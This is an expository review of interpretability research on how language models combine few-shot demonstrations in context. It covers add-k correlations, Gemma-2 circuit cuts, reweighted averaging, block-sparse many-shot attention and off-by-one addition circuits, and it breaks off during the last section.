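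The pattern is very consistent in the two heads of layer 15. For head (15,1), the weakest negative sum for any k was −1.65 and the largest positive sum was 0.20, so the total was −1.45 or lower for all thirty values. Head (13,6) is much less consistent. Its negative sums range from −0.15 to −1.68 and its positive sums go up to 1.03, so the pattern may disappear or reverse for some k. This head reads the residual stream two layers earlier, which leaves fewer layers for earlier pairs to affect later ones. It is also the weakest of the three at carrying k. Either fact could explain the difference, but three heads are too few to tell which one does.

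In a third Llama-3.2-3B head, (14,12), negative correlations do not dominate in this way. However, its published figures are inconsistent, because the average positive sum equals the maximum (0.75) although the minimum is 0. The figures for Qwen's head (21,5) are also inconsistent, because the average negative sum is −0.64 but the smallest in magnitude for any k is given as −1.44. Little can therefore be concluded from either head.

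Head (21,2) in Qwen shows the opposite pattern, with signals that rise and fall together. The head with strong negative correlations, (21,0), is also the only one of Qwen's three main heads with the periodic code. Hu and colleagues say that self-correction exists only partially in Qwen, the best of their models at add-k. A model can evidently do the task well without negative correlations in all its main heads, whatever their role in Llama.

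### How strong the dependence is

These correlations do imply some kind of dependence between the signals. The experimenters chose the inputs at random, and the model computes each signal before it reaches the later pairs or the query. If every signal depended only on its own pair and its place in the prompt, the signals would be independent of one another and the correlations would scatter around zero. With 100 prompts, chance alone would move each correlation about 0.1 from zero. Among ten correlations, the negative ones would then sum to about −0.4 and the positive ones to about 0.4.

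Hu and colleagues don't give this baseline, and the arithmetic in the rest of this section is not theirs either. It matters because the raw totals are hard to interpret. A total of −1.90 over ten pairs is an average correlation of only −0.19, which sounds weak. But five quantities can't all be strongly opposed to one another. If each signal is rescaled to have variance 1, the variance of their sum is

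variance(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) = 5 + 2 × (sum of the ten correlations)

The variance of the five signals' sum can't be negative, so their ten pairwise correlations can't sum to less than −2.5 or average less than −0.25. Head (15,1) reaches three quarters of that limit. The variance of its summed signals is 5 − 3.8 = 1.2, compared with 5 for independent signals, so the sum varies only slightly more than a single signal does. The variance is about 1.5 for head (15,2), about 4 for head (13,6), and 9.5 for Qwen's head (21,2).

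The head's actual estimate of k may not become that much steadier. The rescaling gives all five signals the same variance and the sum weights them equally, but the head multiplies each signal by its attention weight. The measure also covers only the direction of the correct k. Misreading 7 as 9 moves the signal in other directions too, and the correlations don't measure whether later signals reverse that part of the error.

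It is also not entirely clear what the correlations measure. Hu and colleagues set out to correlate the signals that a head extracts, but they describe the measure as an inner product with the residual stream entering the head and don't mention the matrix W. If they did leave W out, the correlations show that the vectors at different outputs depend on one another, but not necessarily in the part that the head reads. The description also omits the attention weights, which helps the argument, because a dependence in the weights alone would only be evidence of reweighted averaging.

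Taken at face value, the correlations are evidence against separate reading, both plain and reweighted. They support stateful computation in the broad sense that later signals depend on earlier demonstrations. Qwen's head (21,2) would also count as stateful, since its correlations are just as far from zero, but nothing there looks like correction. Some early pairs may instead make the prompt's format clearer, which would help the model read all the later ones.

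### What else could make the correlations negative

An error-driven update produces negative correlations. Suppose that each pair gives a reading of k with its own random error, equally large on average for every pair, and that each contribution is the update to an estimate starting from 0. The table gives the resulting correlations for updates at rate 1/t, which produce a running mean, and at a fixed rate of 0.5. The last column is for five quantities that behave alike and always add to the same total, as attention weights would if they covered only these five tokens.

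| Correlation between | Rate 1/t | Rate 0.5 | Fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs 1 and 2 | −0.71 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Pairs 1 and 5 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Pairs 4 and 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sum of all ten | −1.63 | −1.98 | −2.5 |

The sums are similar, but the individual correlations differ widely. With a running mean, only the four correlations that involve the first pair are nonzero. With a fixed rate, the correlations between neighboring pairs are the most negative. With a fixed total, all ten correlations are equal.

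With chance scatter over 100 prompts, the fixed-rate update would give a negative sum of about −2.0 and a positive sum of about 0.05. The running mean would give about −1.9 and 0.24. Head (15,1) shows −1.95 and 0.05, and head (15,2) shows −2.01 and 0.27. These sums are close to the predictions, but ten equal correlations of −0.19, from any cause, would give −1.9 and 0.01 and fit head (15,1) about as well. The ten individual correlations would distinguish these cases, but Hu and colleagues report only the sums.

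A running mean ends at the same value as the ordinary mean, so this kind of correction would change how the model reaches its estimate but would not improve the estimate.

Another plausible cause is that the model discounts redundant evidence. After a very clear first pair, it might take less from the second because that pair adds little. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tentatively suggests a similar explanation for why extra demonstrations bring smaller and smaller gains. Once the informative ones have produced a strong task vector, the signals from the rest may be partly redundant. The correlation test can't distinguish discounting from correction, because in both cases strong support for 7 at one output goes with weaker support for 7 at a later one. They differ when the first signal leans toward a wrong number, such as 9. Correction requires later signals to oppose 9, whereas under discounting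 they would only support 7 at full strength, since nothing has yet made 7 clear.

Normalization in the lower layers could have the same effect. To compute the difference at the third output, the model has to retrieve the third input, and the head that does this divides its attention among all the tokens so far. If the first pair gets a lot of that attention, the third input gets less, and the third signal is weaker. If the pairs that get a lot of attention also have strong signals, the correlation will be negative even if the model has no provisional k to correct. This would still be stateful computation in the broad sense, because the third signal depends on the first pair.

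The choice of prompts could also produce negative correlations, even between independent signals. If an experimenter kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, a weak signal from one pair would tend to appear with strong signals from others, because otherwise the model would have failed and the experimenter would have dropped the prompt. Hu and colleagues describe no such filter, but the model gets 13% of prompts wrong, so the possibility is worth ruling out.

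A simple check that needs no intervention is to compare the signals' average strengths. If the model uses an error-driven update and all the pairs agree, later signals should be much weaker on average than the first. At rate 1/t they would average zero, and at rate 0.5 each would be half the size of the one before. Correlations don't depend on averages, so it isn't possible to tell from the published figures whether the signals shrink this way. Five signals of about equal average strength would rule out a full error-driven update at either rate. At most, the model could be making small adjustments to signals that it otherwise reads separately.

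### Testing for correction directly

Hu and colleagues did not intervene on the signals, for example by disturbing the signal from one demonstration to see whether later ones changed to offset it, or by removing the supposed offset to see whether answers got worse. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that the exact mechanism of the self-correction "remains to be discovered." The figures for more heads and models add further correlations but do not test what causes them.

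As of December 2026, no direct replication or critique of the correlation test appears to have been published. In a related study of word tasks, *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) propose that models accumulate evidence from demonstrations in subspaces. They took residual streams from 200 five-shot prompts for each of six tasks, such as antonyms and capitals, and found directions along which a linear formula predicts the vector at a pair's output from the vectors at its input and separator. In most cases the formula explained over 80% of the variation, against about 1% when they shuffled the outputs. But they pooled all five demonstrations in one regression, without regard to order, so their results are compatible with models simply adding up the evidence. Lee and Vijayan did not test whether a later demonstration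 offsets an earlier one.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* comes closer, because it separates the effect of context on attention weights from its effect on content. The experimenters recorded queries, keys and values from runs where demonstrations could influence one another and runs where they could not, then combined the two sets. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, context in the values improved the function vector's accuracy by at least five percentage points, on average, in only one of 45 settings. If later signals usefully correct earlier ones, removing context from the values should noticeably lower accuracy. However, none of the tasks was add-k, and most used words whose mapping the model already knew, so there was perhaps little to correct.

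A decisive experiment on add-k could start with a prompt whose pairs all add 7 and make the model misread only the first pair. Starting at a layer well below 15, the experimenter would replace the residual stream at the first output with the one from a prompt in which that pair adds 9. The replacement has to start that early so that the change can reach the later outputs before the heads at layer 15 read them. Taking the vector from an ordinary prompt reduces the risk of the misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues described.

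The experimenter would then compare the signals at the other four outputs with those from the unaltered run, leaving attention weights aside. If the model processes each pair separately, these signals stay the same. If it discounts redundant evidence, their support for 7 should grow by a similar amount whether the first pair seems to show 9 or 5. If it corrects errors, they should shift against whichever number the first pair seems to show. Normalization would strengthen or weaken them depending on how much attention the altered token receives, with no special effect on 9.

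A shift against 9 would show that an earlier error causes a later offset, but not that the offset helps. To test whether it helps, the experimenter would leave the misread first pair in place, restore the four later signals to their values from the unaltered run, and hold the attention weights fixed. The method of *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* can do this, since it replaces the values that the final token reads without changing the keys or the query vector. If the offset was useful, the model should now give the right answer less often. In the reverse test, the experimenter would put the shifted signals into a prompt whose first pair the model has read correctly. With no error to offset, the signals should push the answer away from 9.

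*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) shows the value of such a step, though on a different question. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of heads associated with the task or with the strength of their output. Because this was only a correlation, the researchers took prompts the model had answered wrongly and replaced those heads' outputs with their averages from prompts it had answered correctly. This corrected some of the answers but not all of them, which is better evidence of how much the heads matter than the correlation was.

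Llama-3-8B-instruct still gets some add-k answers right without the three main heads, so replacing signals in those heads alone might miss part of the effect. Repeating the replacement for every head that reads from the outputs could reveal any part that was missed.

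## What happens when demonstrations cannot see one another

Hu and colleagues inferred from correlations that the signals in add-k depend on one another. Bakalova and colleagues tested for such dependence more directly by cutting the links between demonstrations in Gemma-2, using words instead of numbers. Their five tasks were copying a word, capitalizing it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. They cut each link in every layer and head at once.

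### Separate reading is enough for three of the five tasks

The experimenters first kept only three kinds of link: from each demonstration's input to its own output, from each output to the final separator, and from the query to the final separator. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations when only these links remain ("separate") and after the experimenters put back some links between demonstrations ("restored").

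| Task | 2B, intact | 2B, separate | 2B, restored | 9B, separate | 27B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | – | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Capital city | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Capitalizing | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Under separate reading, the 2-billion-parameter model keeps at least 85% of its usual accuracy in the first three tasks, but less than 60% in the last two. The larger models score between 0.89 and 1.00 when intact, so separate reading is nearly enough for them on the capital-cities task but fails badly on capitalizing. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

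The capitalization task provides the clearest evidence against the idea that the model reads each demonstration separately. The reduced circuit scores 0.54 with one demonstration and never exceeds 0.55 with three, five, seven or ten, while the intact model improves from 0.39 with one to 0.99 with ten. If each pair supplied a usable signal and the final token averaged them, the reduced circuit should improve at least a little with nine more pairs. Performance is restored by adding back only the links from the outputs of earlier demonstrations to the outputs of later ones.

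For capital cities, the drop is harder to interpret, because the experimenters also cut the links from the demonstrations to the query and most links through the separators. The same cuts lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.23 even with a single demonstration, when there are no links between demonstrations to cut. Some of the loss must therefore come from information no longer reaching the query. Bakalova and colleagues tested the two routes separately in the restored circuit. With ten demonstrations, hiding the earlier countries from the query lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.73, and hiding them from the later demonstrations lowered it to 0.65. Both routes matter, but only the one between demonstrations bears on whether the model processes them separately.

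Gemma-2 was trained with all its links in place, so its failure without them doesn't show that a model trained without them must fail. The same researchers therefore trained small transformers from scratch on 20-dimensional linear regression, with some of the links missing throughout training. Models that read the demonstrations separately did far better than chance. Shallow ones still did clearly worse than shallow models with all the links, because the last position has few layers in which to process what it gathers. Adding links between the outputs closed or nearly closed this gap. A deeper model can make up for much of the missing exchange between demonstrations by processing the pooled signals through more layers.

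### What the restored links carry

A link that matters might carry a provisional estimate of the rule, or something much simpler, such as the fact that all the outputs so far are cities. To find out which, Bakalova and colleagues changed one kind of information at a time. In the capital-city task, for instance, they could feed a link with vectors from a prompt that paired other countries with their true capitals, one that paired countries with the wrong capitals, or one that replaced the cities with random words.

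They first tested the links from the outputs to the final separator, where the model pools its signals. Vectors from other correct pairs worked as well as the originals, so these links carry information about the task rather than the particular words. Wrongly matched pairs ruined performance in four of the five tasks. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy as long as the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports. For that task, the demonstrations only need to show what kind of answer to give, which may explain some of the robustness to random labels that Min and colleagues reported.

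The links between demonstrations carry less information. In the capital-city task, the links between outputs work normally even when they come from pairs with the wrong capitals, and accuracy drops significantly only when the outputs are not cities. Likewise, the links between inputs matter only because they show that the inputs are countries. The capitalization task with three demonstrations is a partial exception. Replacing the earlier outputs with random words in the links between outputs lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.56. Replacing them with the wrong capitalized words lowered it to 0.81, so the links seem to carry a little information about the rule as well. With ten demonstrations, only the type of output mattered. Without that information, the model made more copying errors.

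These results are evidence of state in the broad sense, but they give little support to the idea that the model keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each pair. The links between demonstrations mostly determine what kind of words the task involves. In an add-k prompt, a single pair of numbers already makes the kind of input and output fairly clear.

The experimenters also traced the links to particular heads. Most of the exchange between demonstrations happens in the lower half of the network, and most of the pooling in the middle and upper layers. The pooling heads include most of the top function-vector heads for each task, so the circuit leads to the same vectors that Todd and colleagues found.

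In the softmax formulas of Dragutinović and colleagues, a demonstration gets more weight if it resembles the query. If Gemma-2 worked this way, giving the final token keys or a query vector from a different prompt for the same task should disturb its attention and hurt the answers. These swaps had almost no effect. In the capital-city task with ten demonstrations, accuracy was 0.80 before the swap and 0.81 after either one. But every demonstration in these prompts showed the rule equally well, so there was little to gain by favoring one over another.

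### When most of the demonstrations are ambiguous

Some English verbs, such as "put" and "spread", have the same form in the present and past. A demonstration like put→put fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. Bakalova and colleagues inserted such verbs at random positions in prompts of ten past-tense demonstrations and compared the intact 2-billion-parameter model with a version that read each demonstration separately.

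| Ambiguous verbs out of ten | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Separate reading | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

When the model reads each demonstration separately, it fails almost half the time with seven ambiguous verbs, and most of its wrong answers copy the query. In principle, averaging can handle this case, as it can with Singapore→Singapore, provided that put→put supports both tasks equally. But the model probably treats put→put mainly as copying when it reads it alone, so the final token receives seven signals for copying and three for the past tense.

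Restoring the links between neighboring inputs and neighboring outputs raised accuracy only to 68%. The model also needed the separators this time. A larger set of links, which included several through the separators and connected each output to all later outputs, brought accuracy to 89.9%.

The links between demonstrations could help in two ways. Clear demonstrations might lead the model to read ambiguous ones as past tense, so that put→put no longer suggests copying. Or ambiguous demonstrations might change how the model represents clear ones, so that the clear ones override them. In both cases, only earlier demonstrations can affect later ones.

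To decide between these possibilities, the experimenters replaced the vectors that the final token receives from one kind of demonstration with vectors from prompts whose ten verbs were either all ambiguous or all clear.

| Demonstrations with replaced vectors | Source of the vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 |
| Ambiguous ones | Prompt with only ambiguous verbs | 0.90 |
| Ambiguous ones | Prompt with only clear verbs | 0.94 |
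| Clear ones | Prompt with only ambiguous verbs | 0.02 |
| Clear ones | Prompt with only clear verbs | 0.46 |

Accuracy stays at 0.90 when the experimenters remove the information that passes from the clear demonstrations to the ambiguous ones, so the model doesn't need it. The ambiguous demonstrations are not enough on their own, since accuracy with them alone is 0.02. In the last row, the replacement vectors come from valid past-tense demonstrations, so they should work as well as the originals if the model reads each demonstration separately. Instead, accuracy falls by nearly half. The ambiguous demonstrations must therefore have changed how the model represents the clear ones, and the model relies on that change.

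This looks much like error-driven updating. A clear verb should contribute a lot after several verbs that suggest copying, because there is an error to correct. In a prompt with only clear verbs, the later ones should contribute little because little error remains. But the same numbers would result if a clear demonstration's content stayed fixed and only its weight grew. The patch replaced keys and values together, so the result refutes plain averaging for these prompts but doesn't distinguish reweighting from a state updated in sequence.

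Adding more demonstrations doesn't resolve ambiguity, at least if they are all ambiguous. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared two kinds of prompt, each with two, four or eight demonstrations. In one kind, every demonstration identified the task; in the other, every demonstration was ambiguous. Two Qwen models, one with 235 billion parameters, were more accurate when the demonstrations identified the task, and the gap generally grew with the number of demonstrations. No prompt mixed identifying and ambiguous demonstrations, so every account of how a model combines demonstrations predicts the same result.

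### Signals that add up with shifting weights

Reweighted averaging, in which other demonstrations affect only a demonstration's weight in the average, is the middle position in the dispute. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* makes the most developed case for it, with experiments on six Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models. Two of its researchers, Bakalova and Hahn, also worked on the Gemma-2 circuit study, so the two studies are not independent.

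The study used five ordinary tasks and five with built-in ambiguity. One of the ambiguous tasks was converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, and many characters are the same in both scripts. Another was translating English words into French, and some words, like "menu", don't change.

To get the signal from one demonstration, the experimenters let the final token attend only to that demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector vᵢ. They then tried to rebuild the function vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

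v(full prompt) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights had to be the same for every prompt in a batch, so they could depend on position but not on the words in a particular prompt. In Gemma-2 2B, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real function vector, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 is a perfect match), and accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation. Injecting the sum into prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the accuracy that the real function vector gives.

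Part of this fit arises only because all the signals for a task share a common direction. As a control, the experimenters rebuilt each prompt's vector from other prompts' demonstrations of the same task. The cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and the sum explained 70–80% of the variation. The margin over this control is the evidence that a prompt's own demonstrations add up, and it is much smaller than one would expect from 0.925.

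The fit also gets worse with longer prompts. In a check on two tasks and two Gemma-2 models, the cosine ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 with 20 demonstrations.

The fitted weights changed when demonstrations could see one another. These are the weights for past-tense prompts with five demonstrations, where only the second and fourth verbs were clear:

| Demonstration | 1 | 2, clear | 3 | 4, clear | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
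| Links between demonstrations cut | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Intact model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Later demonstrations tend to count for more when the links between demonstrations are removed, whether or not they are clear. With the links in place, the clear demonstrations count most and the last one no longer counts. Weights that depend only on position could capture this shift because the clear verbs were always in the same two places. If the clear verbs were placed at random, one fixed set of weights would presumably fit less well.

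Attention in the function-vector heads shows the same shift. In past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, the clear ones together received 32% of the attention without the links and 61% with them. Equal attention would have given them 30%. The average clear demonstration went from 1.1 times the attention of the average ambiguous one to about 3.7 times, a change that normalization alone can't produce.

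Even when demonstrations could not see one another, the heads still tended to favor clear demonstrations in the ambiguous tasks. That preference disappeared when the experimenters replaced the ambiguous demonstrations' keys with keys from clear ones in other prompts. A demonstration's own content therefore affects its weight, which is selective averaging, and exchange between demonstrations strengthens the effect.

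In the ordinary tasks, where all demonstrations are equally clear, exchanging information between demonstrations had the milder effect of evening out the attention they received. Without this exchange, later demonstrations get more attention. For capital cities with ten demonstrations, the average position of the attention was 5.98 without exchange and 5.44 with it, close to the midpoint of 5.5.

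To test whether the query or the other demonstrations drive the selection, the experimenters recomputed the final token's query vector from altered prompts and put it into the original run. When the altered prompts used demonstrations from an unrelated task, attention moved away from the clear demonstrations and toward the ambiguous ones. Changing only the query word mostly lowered the total attention on demonstrations and had little effect on which ones the heads attended to most. The ambiguous capitalizing task showed the reverse pattern, so the query word seems to help select the useful demonstrations there. In the other ambiguous tasks, the selection depends mainly on the demonstrations, as reweighted averaging requires.

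It is less clear how the final token comes to attend to useful demonstrations. In exploratory tests, query vectors from prompts with a different rule, such as pairing each input with itself or running the task backwards, often worked about as well as the originals. The query vector may therefore need to contain only rough information about the kind of material involved, rather than a first estimate of the rule to match against the pairs.

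### Routing against content

The earlier patching on ambiguous verbs replaced keys and values together. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* separates them with a two-by-two test that uses one run with links between demonstrations and one without. The routing (keys and queries) can come from either run, and so can the content (values), which gives four function vectors.

Write F(routing, content) for the accuracy that a function vector gives when injected into prompts without demonstrations. A 1 means that the component came from the run with links, and a 0 that it came from the run without them. The total benefit of letting demonstrations see one another is F(1,1) − F(0,0). Suppose, with invented numbers, that F(0,0) = 0.40, F(1,0) = 0.70, F(0,1) = 0.50 and F(1,1) = 0.90. Routing adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.40 if content is already in place, so its contribution depends on the order. The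 Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, takes the average over both orders:

routing share = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

content share = ½[F(0,1) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(1,0)]

In the example, routing gets 0.35 and content 0.15, which together make up the whole gain of 0.50.

The researchers counted a share as active if it was at least 0.05, or five percentage points of accuracy. For the ambiguous tasks, each model had 30 settings, which differed in the task, the number of demonstrations and the positions of the clear ones. The table shows how many settings each share was active in.

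| Model | Routing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 25 | 13 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 28 | 22 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 27 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 19 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 23 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 24 | 1 |

Across all six models, routing was active in 146 of 180 ambiguous settings and content in 56, nearly always together with routing. In the ordinary tasks, neither the routing share nor the content share reached the threshold in 48 of 90 settings. Content from the run with links sometimes made the function vector worse, but these counts have no separate category for such cases.

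This is good evidence that the benefit of exchange comes mainly through the weights, but weaker evidence that content doesn't matter. In Gemma-2 9B, context in the values helped in 22 of 30 ambiguous settings, which reweighted averaging alone can't explain. The two models where content hardly helped are the largest in their families, but three models per family are too few to attribute this to size, and in Gemma the benefit from content increased from 2B to 9B.

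Reweighting isn't strictly necessary for ambiguous tasks either. The same work analyzes a simplified one-layer transformer that has to tell two tasks apart. Its attention score for a pair can depend only on that pair and the query. If the optimal model beats chance, it gives ambiguous pairs less attention than clear ones in any prompt that contains both. So selective averaging could in principle be enough, provided that the model can recognize an ambiguous pair without seeing the others. But a language model has to handle far more than two possible tasks, and a pair that is ambiguous in one prompt may be clear in another.

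*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) offers another way to separate routing from content, without cutting anything. The method subtracts a head's average contribution for given types of token from its contribution in a particular prompt, then divides the remainder into unusual attention and unusual content. On few-shot tasks, heads with large remainders gave function vectors about as good as those from the slower causal search. But the remainder includes any dependence on context, even an output's dependence on its own input, so the method would need adapting before it could separate one demonstration's influence from another's.

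### Why additive signals can still be stateful

When the experimenters isolated a demonstration's signal in the intact model, they restricted only what the final token could attend to. The demonstration still received information from all the earlier ones, so v₃ may already reflect demonstrations 1 and 2. The weighted sum therefore doesn't prove that models process their demonstrations separately.

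A sequential process can produce a perfect sum. In the deep version of the update that Ding and colleagues analyzed, the contributions add up exactly to the final estimate, even though the pair after a faulty one contributes only a correction of the faulty pair's error. Additivity describes only the pooling step, so we can't infer from it how each signal was produced.

The runs in which demonstrations cannot see one another are therefore the ones that test whether the model reads each demonstration separately. The weighted sum also fits in these runs, but how well the resulting function vectors work is more relevant. In just over half of the ordinary settings, letting demonstrations exchange information did not improve performance by at least five points through either route. It did produce a gain of that size in 149 of the 180 settings with ambiguous tasks.

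That seems more favorable to separate reading than the Gemma-2 circuits were, and the choice of measure explains part of the difference. Bakalova and colleagues scored the model's answers, which also get worse when the query can't see the demonstrations. A function vector is inserted into a fresh prompt, so that loss doesn't affect its score. The choice of tasks also matters. The five ordinary tasks in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* include a version of capitalizing with ambiguous words, but not plain capitalizing, the task that most needed links between demonstrations.

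With ambiguous verbs, clear demonstrations changed in response to ambiguous ones. Given the two-by-two results, much of that change was probably in their keys, which would make the clear demonstrations attract more attention. A plot of the vectors from one leading head supports this. In the ambiguous tasks, the keys of clear and ambiguous demonstrations overlap when the links are missing and separate when the links are present, with the clear demonstrations' keys closer to the query vectors. But the patching showed the effect in Gemma-2 2B, where content was active in 13 of 30 settings. Reweighting is the larger part of the explanation for that model, and there is likely also some state in the stricter sense, with changed content.

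Neither study blocked attention between demonstrations in add-k prompts. Doing so in Llama-3-8B-instruct, and then separating where its three main heads attend from what information they carry, would show whether the negative correlations there reflect anything necessary for the model's performance.

### Hundreds of demonstrations in blocks

Long prompts allow a different test, because researchers can remove most of the attention links between a thousand demonstrations and still leave many in place. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) divided the demonstrations into blocks and limited which earlier blocks each block could attend to, while the query could attend to everything. They wanted to know whether long prompts help because the query has more demonstrations to draw on or because each demonstration has more context.

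Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*. Their main aim was to save computation. The table shows accuracy in percent with 50 demonstrations per block. The first column of results is for 500 demonstrations from Banking-77, a set of bank customers' messages with 77 possible labels. The second averages results over five classification datasets with 800 to 1,150 demonstrations each. Both studies used long-context versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

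| Each block can attend to itself and | Bertsch and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| all earlier blocks | 80.0 | 84 |
| the first block and the two before it | 77.5 | 82 |
| the first block and the one before it | 75.1 | – |
| the first block | 62.2 | 27 |
| the one before it | 51.2 | – |
| nothing else | 18.7 | 9 |

When each block could attend to the first block and the two before it, the model lost only two or three points. Once blocks held about ten demonstrations, adding more blocks of the same size greatly raised accuracy, even though each demonstration had hardly any more context. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because the query can attend to more relevant demonstrations, rather than because each demonstration is encoded with more context from the others.

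This evidence favors averaging, specifically selective averaging based on the query. A model that had to refine one estimate through a thousand demonstrations in turn would struggle if most of the links between them were removed.

But demonstrations are far from isolated under the successful pattern. With blocks of 50, a demonstration at the end of the prompt can attend directly to as many as 199 others. It can also receive information indirectly from further back, because the blocks it attends to have attended to earlier ones. In a prompt of ten blocks, information from the start could reach the end within five of the model's 32 layers. The experiment shows that direct long-range attention is unnecessary, but demonstrations could still exchange a good deal of information indirectly.

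Results with smaller blocks support the opposite conclusion. When blocks held fewer than ten demonstrations, accuracy on Banking-77 was close to zero, and attending to many such blocks was worse than attending to just one. Demonstrations apparently help with the query only when they share a block with some others. Sorting the demonstrations by label, so that most of each one's neighbors have the same label, also lowered accuracy. On Clinic-150, a dataset with 151 labels, accuracy fell by 25.7 points at 1,169 demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needs demonstrations with different labels near one another.

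The collapse to 9% or 19% with isolated blocks is weaker evidence against the averaging view than it looks. Each block contains 50 demonstrations that can attend to one another, far more than the ten in the Gemma-2 prompts, where processing demonstrations separately worked for three tasks. Lack of context is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. Language models tend to direct much of their attention to the beginning of a text, whatever its content. If a block can't attend to the beginning, the model may produce vectors unlike those it produced in training. That would explain why access to the first block alone lifted accuracy from 18.7% to 62.2% on Banking-77, but not why the same access gave only 27% in the larger comparison. Xiao and colleagues observe that this attention pattern works only with fewer than four blocks, and that other groups who used it had to fine-tune their models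 first. A fine-tuned model may need much less exchange between blocks than Llama 2 does here.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a block's saved vectors still work when the blocks are reordered. They processed the demonstrations once, letting each block attend to the first block and the two before it, and saved the keys and values. For each query, they then selected the most relevant blocks and joined them with new position numbers. Reversing the saved blocks, apart from the first, lowered average accuracy from 83.4% to 79.4%. When the model processed the reversed text afresh, accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 85.7%, so the larger drop probably occurs because the saved vectors contain information about the blocks that used to precede them. Vectors computed from single demonstrations would not contain this information.

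## Off-by-one addition and the gap between expected and given answers

An error-driven update compares the answer given in a demonstration with the one the model predicted. In add-k, the model has no particular number to predict at the first arrow, but in off-by-one addition it can predict the ordinary sum from the start. A typical prompt is "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", and the answer is 7 because every result is one more than the ordinary sum. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) traces how models learn to add the extra 1 and identifies attention heads that seem to record the mismatch at each demonstration.

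### Six models learn the extra 1

The main test used 100 prompts with up to 32 demonstrations and numbers from 0 to 999. The correct final answer never appeared among the earlier answers, so a model couldn't succeed by copying. Ye and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Phi-4, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3. All six learned the task to some extent and became more accurate with more demonstrations. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight demonstrations. The slides for *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Ren and Jia, 2026) show Llama-3 answering 2+2=5 after the single demonstration 1+1=3.

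On single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 scored 33% with four demonstrations and 86% with sixteen, while Llama-2, the oldest model, scored 6%. Gemma-2 may have succeeded partly by copying, since it and Mistral both did better when the correct answer had already appeared in the prompt.

Models can fail at tasks they were trained on. Ye and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on five-shot prompts, half with ordinary addition and half with off-by-one addition. These models scored 54% on ordinary prompts and 42% on off-by-one prompts, roughly what they would get by guessing which rule applied. Models trained on ordinary and off-by-two prompts scored 76% on off-by-one addition, which they had never seen, but at most 16% on either task they had trained on. They seem to have averaged the two training tasks, which is different from averaging the demonstrations in a prompt.

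### Following one path at a time

Path patching is a form of activation patching in which the change can spread only along a chosen route. Ye and colleagues ran each model on an off-by-one prompt and on an ordinary prompt with the same addition problems. They took one head's output from the ordinary run, let it affect only a chosen target in the off-by-one run, and checked whether the answer moved from 7 back toward 6. The target could be the final output or another head's query, key or value.

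They measured the movement with the difference between two scores:

F = score of the ordinary sum − score of the off-by-one answer

r = (F after the patch − F before it) / (F before it − F in the ordinary run)

If r is 0, the patch has no effect, and if r is −100%, the model favors the ordinary sum as strongly as it does in the ordinary run. With sixteen demonstrations, Gemma-2's average F was 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts, so a patch that raised F from −1.26 to 0.85 would have an r of −25%.

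Ye and colleagues used four demonstrations when searching for the circuit to save compute, although Gemma-2 gets only 33% of answers right with that many. The search is still informative because a head can shift the scores even in a prompt that the model answers wrongly. But it may miss heads that matter only once the model has learned the rule well. They tested the resulting circuit with sixteen demonstrations.

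### From a draft sum to the extra 1

Gemma-2 9B has 42 layers with 16 heads each. The search found 18 relevant heads in three groups.

| Group | Layers | Where the heads act | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight previous-token heads | 29–38 | Each given answer | The "=" just before it |
| Six function-induction heads | 25–39 | The final "=" | The given answers in the demonstrations |
| Four consolidation heads | 40–41 | The final "=" | That "=" and the start of the text |

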